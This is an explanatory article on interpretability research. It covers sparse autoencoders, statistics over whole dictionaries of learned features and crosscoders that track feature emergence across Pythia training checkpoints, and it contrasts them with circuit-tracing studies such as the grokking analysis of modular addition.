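# What statistics over whole populations of learned features reveal about neural network training

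## Features, dictionaries and the numbers that can be counted

The internal state of a trained neural network is a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, often rewrite that state as a combination of learned features. Each feature is active in a particular kind of context, such as text in Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. One layer of a large model can yield millions of features, too many for anyone to read, so researchers also compute population statistics over all the features or a large sample of them. These statistics include how many features are never active, how often the others are active, how many reappear when the extraction is repeated, and how they are distributed across the network's layers. They might show how training built a model and where it went wrong,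 but they might also depend mostly on the method used to extract the features.

### Activations and superposition

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes a series of vectors for each token, called activations. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron. The entries of the matrix and the constant vector are the weights, which training adjusts. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of this kind, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, with attention layers, which move information between token positions. Both kinds take their input from the residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole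 network, and add their output back to it. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers compare a model with its earlier states.

Individual neurons are difficult units to study because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions.

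Levine illustrates this with five unit vectors in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so no two are perpendicular. If two concepts with neighbouring vectors are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Projecting it onto the first vector gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, which does little harm while few concepts are present at once. The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

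*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which two concepts share a single number line, one as +1 and the other as −1. A readout that separates the positive and negative parts recovers both concepts, except when they occur together and cancel to zero. The rarer the concepts, the less often this happens. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, they coincide once in 10,000 tokens.

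*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first demonstrated superposition unambiguously, in small artificial networks, and warned that it was unclear what would carry over to real ones. That doubt has since grown. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the best-known polysemantic neurons had other causes, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. These objections weaken the case for decomposing MLP layers more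 than the case for decomposing the residual stream. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found the residual stream's coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for the decomposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it has two steps:

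f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row for each of the m features, where m is the width of the dictionary. The vectors b and c are learned constants, and the nonlinearity ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result f lists how strongly each feature is active on this token, and most of its entries should be zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the active features. Each vector dᵢ has length 1 and is called the decoder direction of feature i. It is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. A feature is therefore a direction together with a rule for when it is active. Some authors call it a "latent".

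Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction loss. The sum after it is the L1 penalty, which grows with the activity of every feature and so pushes most features to zero; λ sets its strength. The decoder directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

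The penalty also shrinks the values of features that stay active. If a single feature should have the value 1 on some token, the loss at value f is (1 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the feature gets the value 0.9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with the TopK rule, which drops the penalty, keeps only the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder produces 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.5, ReLU leaves three features active, while TopK with k = 2 leaves the first two. With TopK the researcher chooses the number of active features directly, whereas with the L1 method they can reach it only by adjusting λ through trial and error.

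Dictionaries come in very different sizes. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to several layers, models or checkpoints at once, so that they share one list of features.

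### Learned features and underlying features

The training loss does not measure how the model uses its activations, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the network's underlying features from the entries in a dictionary. They suppose that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions belonging to the network, and they want a dictionary with a close match for each direction. An underlying feature is one of these directions, which the model uses whether or not any dictionary has found it. "Feature" alone means a dictionary entry. Shi and colleagues stress that the researcher chooses the dictionary's width, while the number of underlying features is unknown, so a dictionary of 30 million entries does not establish that the model has 30 million underlying features.

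A learned dictionary may not match the network's underlying features. Classical theory, as Levine summarises it, guarantees that the true dictionary is recoverable when the data are exactly sparse and the combinations of active directions are well spread. Network activations break the second condition because concepts occur together. Suppose two perpendicular underlying features are always active together, each with value 1. A dictionary that lists both has an L1 penalty of 2λ. One that lists only their diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a single feature of value √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, although the model may use the two directions for different purposes.

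Evidence that a model uses a learned feature has to come from outside the loss. Researchers usually test for this by ablation, which means removing the feature from the activation, letting the model finish its computation, and measuring how much the output worsens. When Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature for Arabic script, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, which links the feature to the model's behaviour as well as to a pattern in the text. They left open whether models are composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

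### Counting features

Three of the basic statistics need only a dictionary and a sample of text. The firing frequency of a feature is the share of tokens on which it is active. The sparsity level, often written L0 or k, is the average number of features active on a token. A dead feature is never active on a stated sample, and the dead share is the number of dead features divided by the width.

This example uses an invented dictionary of six features and the sentence "The bridge opened in 1937, and traffic crossed it", which has ten tokens, counting the comma as one.

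| Feature | Active on | Firing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A, grammatical words | The, in, and, it | 0.4 |
| B, transport | bridge, traffic, crossed | 0.3 |
| C, past-tense verbs | opened, crossed | 0.2 |
| D, years | 1937 | 0.1 |
| E, breaks between clauses | the comma, and | 0.2 |
| F, Arabic script | nothing | 0 |

Eight tokens have one active feature, while "and" and "crossed" have two. That makes 12 activations over 10 tokens, a sparsity level of 1.2. One feature in six is dead, or about 17%.

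The firing frequencies also add up to 1.2, because they count the same 12 activations by row instead of by token. In any dictionary, the average firing frequency equals the sparsity level divided by the width. For a TopK dictionary with k = 32 and 32,768 features, it is 1 in 1,024, regardless of the model the dictionary was trained on. Since these two settings determine the average, only the spread of frequencies around it can carry information about the model. Researchers usually plot that spread as a histogram on a logarithmic scale.

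Feature F shows how much the dead share depends on the sample. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues, and a feature that fires at that rate would be silent on ten randomly drawn tokens almost 99% of the time. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use ten million tokens, but a feature that fires once in ten million tokens still has about a 37% chance of being counted as dead. Many of the histograms in *Towards Monosemanticity* have a separate hump of features near that frequency, almost none of them interpretable. The paper treats the hump as an artefact of training the autoencoder, not a property of the transformer.

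Papers also define dead features differently. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a dead feature as one that never activates on any input, which no finite sample can confirm. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors point in sufficiently similar directions, regardless of whether it fires. Even under one definition, the share of dead features depends on settings such as dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues found that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of features were dead in dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features, all trained on the same layer of the same model.

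### Matching two dictionaries

Comparing dictionaries requires a rule for when two features are the same. The common measure is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3/5 = 0.6. A feature's best-match cosine is its highest cosine with any feature of the other dictionary. Many studies count a match when this value is above 0.7, which corresponds to an angle below about 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient in two dimensions but demanding in a thousand, where the cosine between two random directions is rarely above 0.1 or below -0.1.

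The two main applications are measuring stability and measuring universality. Stability is the chance that a feature reappears when researchers retrain the dictionary with another random seed, which sets its starting weights. Universality means that the same features recur in models trained separately. It is harder to measure because two models do not share a coordinate system, so their feature directions cannot be compared directly. Bricken and colleagues instead correlated activations over the same 41 million tokens and found a counterpart to their Arabic feature in a second model, with a correlation of 0.91.

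The matching rule affects the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs features one to one and finds two humps in the similarities, one for features with a close counterpart and one for "orphans" whose partner is more or less unrelated. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows several features to have the same best match, which can raise but not lower the share of features above the similarity threshold. The paper counts a feature as stable if it has a match in every other seed, and computes the stable share over the whole dictionary unless it specifies live features only. In the six-feature example, four stable features would be 67% of the dictionary but 80% of its five live features.

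Dictionary width also affects how many features recur across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), dictionaries fitted to one model from different seeds shared 91.8% of their features at width 512 and 54.5% at width 32,768, though the sparsity level also doubled, from 32 to 64. A wider dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting), or leave a general feature inactive where a more specific one has taken over its direction (absorption). The second dictionary may still capture the content of a feature that has no match in it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable features seldom recur individually, but the space they jointly span does.

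A layer profile plots any of these statistics against depth. To make one, the researcher fits a dictionary at each layer, ideally with equal width and sparsity, and runs the same text through all of them. Public collections make this practical. Gemma Scope, which Shi and colleagues describe, has more than 400 sparse autoencoders and covers every layer of two open models. But autoencoders do not train equally well everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues got many dead features in all but the early MLP layers, and they treated this as a shortcoming of their training method.

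### Circuits, and the question at issue

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Cunningham and colleagues traced one back from a late feature that predicts a closing parenthesis. They collected contexts in which the feature was strongly active, ablated the features of the previous layer one at a time, ranked them by how much the late feature's activation fell, and repeated the procedure on the layer before. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through MLP neurons instead of learned features. Circuit tracing also extends beyond small models, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production system. Circuit work explains one behaviour and tests the explanation by intervening on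 the parts. Counting covers the whole dictionary at once, but we cannot tell what a feature is for from its firing frequency or match share.

Any population statistic may reflect the dictionary used to measure the model rather than the model itself. One way to check is to vary the dictionary's width, sparsity level and seed while keeping the model fixed. Another is a random-weight control, which repeats the measurement on an untrained network to see how much of the result needs no training. Researchers hold roughly four positions. Supporters of the population view think that changes in the whole set of features, followed across layers and checkpoints, show what training built and when. Supporters of the circuit view think that only a traced computation, confirmed by intervention, can establish that a model has acquired an ability or a fault. Supporters of the dictionary view think that feature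 counts mostly reflect the autoencoder's width, sparsity level and seed. Supporters of the dictionary-free view also want to measure the whole network, but they compute their statistics directly from the weights, activations or errors, without using learned features.

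## The case for reading training from whole populations of features

Every step of training adjusts all of a network's weights, yet researchers usually track progress with a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should study models as processes that change over time. They point to work showing that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt gains in separate skills, which become visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example. Supporters of studying whole populations of features want a comparable breakdown of the network's interior.

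A circuit study starts from a behaviour the researcher has chosen, so it can show when that behaviour appeared and little else. A list of features that covers a whole layer needs no such choice. If the list also records when each feature appeared, how strong it became and when it faded, researchers can ask whether features arrive steadily or in waves, whether simple ones come first, and whether new ones replace old ones. These are patterns in the population that cannot be seen in any single feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the formation and drift of features as a separate topic from the use of training history to discover individual mechanisms.

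Olah (2023) described an early version of this hope in *Interpretability Dreams*. He repeated an earlier comparison of studying circuits to studying tiny veins, and asked whether networks also have something like organs. He found it encouraging that some features form families, groups that differ in a single variable, such as the angle of the edge that an image network detects. If millions of features fall into families, researchers don't have to study them one at a time. Olah also speculated that each circuit might reduce the loss by some amount, and that some circuits might need simpler ones to form first. A map of these dependencies could then explain both the course of training and the gains from larger models.

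He called these ideas extremely speculative and thought superposition was hiding most of the structure in language models. The population view originally depended on circuit work, because he wanted any larger-scale claim to rest on statements about circuits, which researchers can check directly.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

To follow features through training, researchers need a way to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint does not provide one, because even when two autoencoders are fitted to the same model from different seeds, many of their features differ. If a feature is missing from the later checkpoint's autoencoder, the model may have lost it, or the autoencoder may have failed to find it.

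A crosscoder avoids this matching problem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to compare layers and models, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to the checkpoints of a single training run. They run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activation at one layer. Each token then has n activation vectors, x(1) to x(n), one per checkpoint. The encoder combines all of them into one list of feature values:

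f = σ(E(1)x(1) + E(2)x(2) + … + E(n)x(n) + b)

Each checkpoint t has its own encoder matrix E(t), but there is only one list f. The function σ sets most of its entries to zero, as ReLU or TopK does in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

x̂(t) = c(t) + f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + … + fₘdₘ(t)

Feature i therefore has one value on each token but n decoder vectors, dᵢ(1) to dᵢ(n), which can differ in direction and length. These vectors belong to the same feature because they contribute on the same tokens. Earlier work on layers identified a feature by its direction, but Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drift considerably from layer to layer.

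The loss adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty over all checkpoints. In the version of Lindsey and colleagues, the term for checkpoint t is

‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁(t)‖ + f₂‖d₂(t)‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ(t)‖)

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, every decoder vector has length 1. Here the lengths can vary, and the penalty grows with them. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on some token, and late in training the activation contains a component of length 2 for that feature. A decoder vector of length r in the right direction then gives a loss of (2 − r)² + λr. With λ = 0.2, this is smallest at r = 1.9. At an early checkpoint where the component is missing, the loss is r² + λr, which is smallest at r = 0 because any greater length increases both the reconstruction error and the penalty.

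A feature's decoder norm (the length of its decoder vector) should be near zero when the feature is absent and grow as the feature becomes stronger. Plotting the norm against training steps shows how the feature developed. Only the shape of the curve is meaningful, because halving a feature's values and doubling all its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Researchers therefore usually divide each curve by its own maximum.

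Ge and colleagues changed the penalty so that it levels off for large contributions and does little to shrink strong features. They also changed the activation rule to decide separately at each checkpoint whether a feature is active. The rule multiplies the feature's value by its decoder norm at that checkpoint and compares the product with a learned threshold. For example, if a feature has a value of 3 and a threshold of 0.5, it is off at a checkpoint where its decoder norm is 0.1, because the product is 0.3, and active where the norm is 0.4, because the product is 1.2. As a side effect, the decoder norm of an absent feature stays slightly above zero instead of falling to exactly zero.

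### The wave of new features near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied two open language models from the Pythia family, one with 160 million weights and the other with 6.9 billion. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints per model, from step 0, when the weights are still random, to step 143,000. Ge and colleagues used 32 of these, with all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of training. For each model, they fitted a crosscoder to one middle layer, with 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder was about as accurate and sparse as a sparse autoencoder fitted to that checkpoint alone.

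Most features followed one of two courses. Initialisation features were already present at step 0, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then faded slowly. Other researchers have also found features in untrained networks. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000, only 0.7% of the way through training, and reached full strength at widely varying times afterwards. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually.

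Smaller crosscoders on all twelve layers of the 160-million-weight model showed the same pattern in most middle layers. In the first two layers, most features were present from the start, which fits other evidence that early layers mostly represent single tokens.

Most emergent features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues defined a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and most lifetimes covered more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are concentrated in early training, a long lifetime on this measure shows that a feature both arrived early and survived. A feature that passes the threshold at step 1,000 and stays above it to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%), while one that appears at step 14,000 and also stays to the end is present at only 12 (38%).

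The directions of emergent features also changed around step 1,000. Their decoder vectors before and after that point were nearly perpendicular, but afterward they rotated slowly and stayed clearly similar to their first direction after the turn. The turn is weaker evidence than the wave, because an emergent feature has only a small decoder norm before step 1,000, and the fit barely constrains the direction of a vector that contributes almost nothing. The near-perpendicular angles may partly be another sign that the features had not yet formed.

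More complex features tended to peak later in training. Ge and colleagues drew 100 emergent features at random and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of each from the passages where it was most active, on a scale from 1 for a single word to 5 for a rich theme that unites varied contexts. The correlation between this score and the step at which the feature peaked was 0.309. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, though with only 100 features the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.12 and 0.48.

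A second test on the larger model used fixed rules instead of ratings. Features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features and features tied to a specific kind of context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features are active when a token recurs, and they help the model repeat whatever followed it the first time. It makes sense that they appeared later, because a model can find what followed an earlier token only if positions carry information about the token before them.

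### How well decoder norms track features

All these histories assume that the decoder norm measures a feature's presence at each checkpoint. One reason to doubt this is that the encoder takes in every checkpoint at once, so activations from the end of training affect whether a feature counts as active even at step 0. Ge and colleagues tested the assumption by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether each feature was active from a single checkpoint's activations. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms, meaning that the probes generally predicted well where the norm was large and poorly where it was small. This is good evidence for the measure, although it comes from a crosscoder with 6,144 features, a sixteenth of the width used for the main results on the same model.

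*fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders fitted across layers, decoder norms spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activity. This gives some reason for caution about crosscoders fitted across checkpoints, which have a similar design, though the same may not happen there.

A wide crosscoder can also split one feature into several, each active during a different stretch of training. Ge and colleagues found three such features for long passages of repeated text in their largest dictionary. They then searched for similar features in dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one active feature for this concept at every width, but wider dictionaries used more features in succession to represent it over training. Here a count of births and deaths would record several events where the model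 only refined one concept. Ge and colleagues describe these cases as rare and mostly confined to features that are active very often. Crosscoders that compare a model before and after fine-tuning can similarly misassign a shared feature to only one of the two models.

### Two phases of pretraining

The loss falls fastest at the beginning of training, before most emergent features exist, so the model must be learning something else then. Ge and colleagues propose that it learns token frequencies. The simplest are unigram frequencies, which describe how common each token is overall. Bigram frequencies describe how common each token is after a given preceding token.

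A model that knows only how often each token occurs can't reduce its average loss below the entropy of the token distribution. In a language with two tokens, one making up 75% of all text and the other 25%, that limit is 0.81 bits per token, compared with a loss of 1 bit for a model that always guesses 50–50. Ge and colleagues estimated the real unigram and bigram distributions from 10 million tokens and compared them with the models' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Both divergences dropped to low values early in training, as the loss approached the limits set by the unigram and bigram entropies.

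They combine this with the wave of emergent features into a two-phase account of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The model first fits token frequencies, in the statistical learning phase, and then reduces the loss further by forming sparse features in superposition, in the feature learning phase.

Their second line of support is geometric. They define the dimensionality of feature i at a given checkpoint as

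Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / [(uᵢ · d₁)² + (uᵢ · d₂)² + … + (uᵢ · dₘ)²]

where uᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. The denominator measures how much all features together, including feature i itself, extend along its direction. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, a full dimension to itself. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have D = ½ each.

In the earlier example of superposition, five unit vectors point to the corners of a pentagon. For each vector the denominator is 2.5, so D = 0.4, and the five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. If all five pointed the same way, each would have D = 0.2 and the total would be 1. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. It reaches that limit when the features spread evenly over the space, and it falls when they crowd together. Lengthening or shortening all the vectors by the same factor does not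 change the total.

The total fell and then rose around the turning point in both Pythia models. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialisation features start in weak superposition, and that training then compresses them to make room for the emergent ones. The total ended at about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. It ended lower in the larger model, which they attribute to that model's dictionary being smaller relative to its size. The final level therefore depends on the dictionary's width, though the fall and rise appeared in both models.

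The two-phase account rests mainly on events that coincide in time, and later evidence complicates its first half. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the network's last matrix, which converts the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with a noun several tokens back. By training step 512, a probe on the final activation could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance.

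Bigram frequencies cannot supply this information, because the preceding token is "cabinet". The model therefore already represented some grammar before the wave of emergent features, but its readout could not yet express it. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and He and colleagues looked at the last layer instead of a middle one. Still, the unigram and bigram results come from the model's outputs, so they may make its early learning look more purely statistical than it was.

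### Linking features to subject–verb agreement

A history of features matters more if it explains changes in what the model can do. Ge and colleagues tested whether it does on three kinds of task, with 1,000 examples each. In one version of subject–verb agreement, the model must continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" instead of "is". They measured performance as m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They also paired each sentence with a corrupted version that switches the subject between singular and plural.

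They estimated each feature's contribution as

contribution of feature i = [fᵢ(original) − fᵢ(corrupted)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

The first factor is the change in the feature's value between the two sentences, and the second is the change in m per unit of that value. If a feature has the value 2 on the plural sentence and 0 on the singular one, and each unit adds 0.3 to m, the feature contributes 0.6. The second factor can vary, so they averaged it over ten points between the two sentences.

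The most important features in the smaller model appeared in a plausible order. Features for plural nouns came first, followed by one that marks compound subjects and the phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk", and then two that mark where such phrases end. Each of the last three was the largest contributor at a different point during training. The model thus kept changing how it solved the task, which a study of the final checkpoint alone would miss.

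Ablation confirmed that these features matter. Removing a few tens of top-ranked features reliably destroyed performance, and keeping only those features largely restored it. The exception was the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", where removing the top features hurt performance but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it.

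The paper's strongest causal evidence comes from these interventions on a few dozen features. The histories yielded candidates without anyone choosing features in advance, but linking those candidates to behaviour required methods that researchers also use to trace circuits.

### Passing a dictionary from one checkpoint to the next

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fits crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints instead of fitting one to the whole run. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that uses ordinary sparse autoencoders instead of crosscoders. It fits an autoencoder to the first checkpoint, uses the result as the starting point for the second, and continues this way to the end of training. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout. In the paper's example, the first fit took 300 million tokens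 and each later one took at most 15 million.

The justification is that activations change little between neighbouring training steps. Xu and colleagues prove that, if gradients are bounded and the model depends smoothly on its weights, the change in activations per step is at most proportional to the learning rate. But they acknowledge that this guarantee does not extend to gaps as large as those between public checkpoints, which are often 1,000 steps apart.

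Xu and colleagues' main results come from a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and they describe three phases. At first there are features for single tokens and a lot of noise, then features for broader concepts emerge, and finally both kinds settle. To measure how far a feature has formed, they took the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they computed the average similarity between the model's activations on these tokens and subtracted the average for randomly chosen tokens. This difference was high from the start for single-token features but began lower and rose smoothly for concept features, so they conclude that most features form gradually. Ge and colleagues used a different measure and found both gradual and abrupt formation.

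Both studies also report that features keep rotating late into training, but they define a persistent feature differently. A crosscoder feature is defined by the tokens on which it is active, so its direction can change while its meaning stays the same. An SAE-Track feature is an entry that each dictionary inherits from the previous one, and its meaning can change too. Xu and colleagues found features that began with one word and ended with a different word or a broader concept. Some of these changes may come from refitting the dictionary, so they advise against expecting to track the earliest features consistently. Features whose meaning had already settled still drifted in direction, which agrees with the slow rotation in the crosscoders.

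The procedure might also create the pattern it finds, for instance if early features occupy the dictionary and leave too little room for later ones. Xu and colleagues checked this by running the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint, and the overall course of formation and alignment stayed the same. In one of the two GPT-2 models they tested, all activations became nearly parallel very early in training, which disrupted the tracking until the model recovered. They also labelled features by hand, which introduces some subjectivity.

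SAE-Track is more practical than a crosscoder for monitoring a training run because it can process each checkpoint as soon as it is saved. A crosscoder needs all its checkpoints together, and its memory and compute use grow in proportion to their number.

### How firm the date is

Ge and colleagues list this as a limitation because it restricts how finely they can divide training. Pythia also has no published checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so a wave "around step 1,000" could have started at any point in a fairly wide interval. Ge and colleagues also note that their tasks were simple and that all their evidence comes from Pythia. The two models they compared share training data and much of their recipe, so similar results from them are weaker support than similar results from unrelated models would be. SAE-Track extends the evidence somewhat, since the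 phases it describes also appeared in GPT-2 models trained on other data.

The learning-rate warmup in the shared recipe may have caused the wave. Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises during warmup, which ends at step 1,430. He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the readout's weights instead of to activations, and found that feature strengths and directions changed most between steps 512 and 1,600 in three Pythia models. This period overlaps with the wave and includes the end of warmup. They then trained small models with 31 million weights. Halving the warmup did not change the typical time at which readout features peaked, but quadrupling the readout's learning rate moved it from step 64 to step 32. Warmup therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the readout's timing, although nobody has run the same experiment on the features of the middle layers.

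The timing also depended little on the choice of dictionary. Of the 21 dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia readouts, 20 gave the same period and the other gave an adjacent one. In OLMo-2-7B, a model with a different design and training recipe, the readout changed most at 1–3% of the way through training, but the peak did not stand out clearly from chance.

The shares of features that faded early, persisted or emerged late were much less robust, and varied with the dictionary's width and sparsity level. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features faded early. When He and colleagues fitted another dictionary to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

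## The case for studying individual circuits instead

Supporters of studying circuits want to know what a model computes and what would change it, and they argue that counting features shows neither. The crosscoder work partly supports this argument, since Ge and colleagues could connect their feature histories to grammar only by tracing the model's answers back to particular features.

In a simple example of what tracing adds, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their trace suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as this explanation predicts.

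Features that look alike can also have different effects, which a count would miss. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and promote green-related output. When the model is asked what colour grass is, suppressing the first feature changes its answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for green's code.

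For each of ten sets of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 then had to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that affected a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to. Connections therefore seem to carry causal information that the usual descriptions lack, although the test was small and the ranking was still unreliable.

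### Grokking in modular addition

The best example of using a circuit to explain training comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but it failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

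The trained network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last step gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. This formula also accounts for the remainder, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles and so leaves the score unchanged.

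A single frequency may barely distinguish the correct answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the correct answer gets a cosine of 1 and an answer that is off by one gets 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and each of its neighbours scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, whereas removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%. They then turned these two interventions into measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints:

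- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only the five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

Together they divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
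|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary loss curves barely moved for 8,000 epochs while the network was replacing one solution with another. The network improved suddenly only when it shed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that needs smaller ones. Their networks never showed this sudden improvement, known as grokking, without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Their account therefore explains both what the network computed and what would have prevented grokking.

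Both measures rely on five frequencies taken from the finished network, so nobody could have computed restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without first completing the run and working out the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

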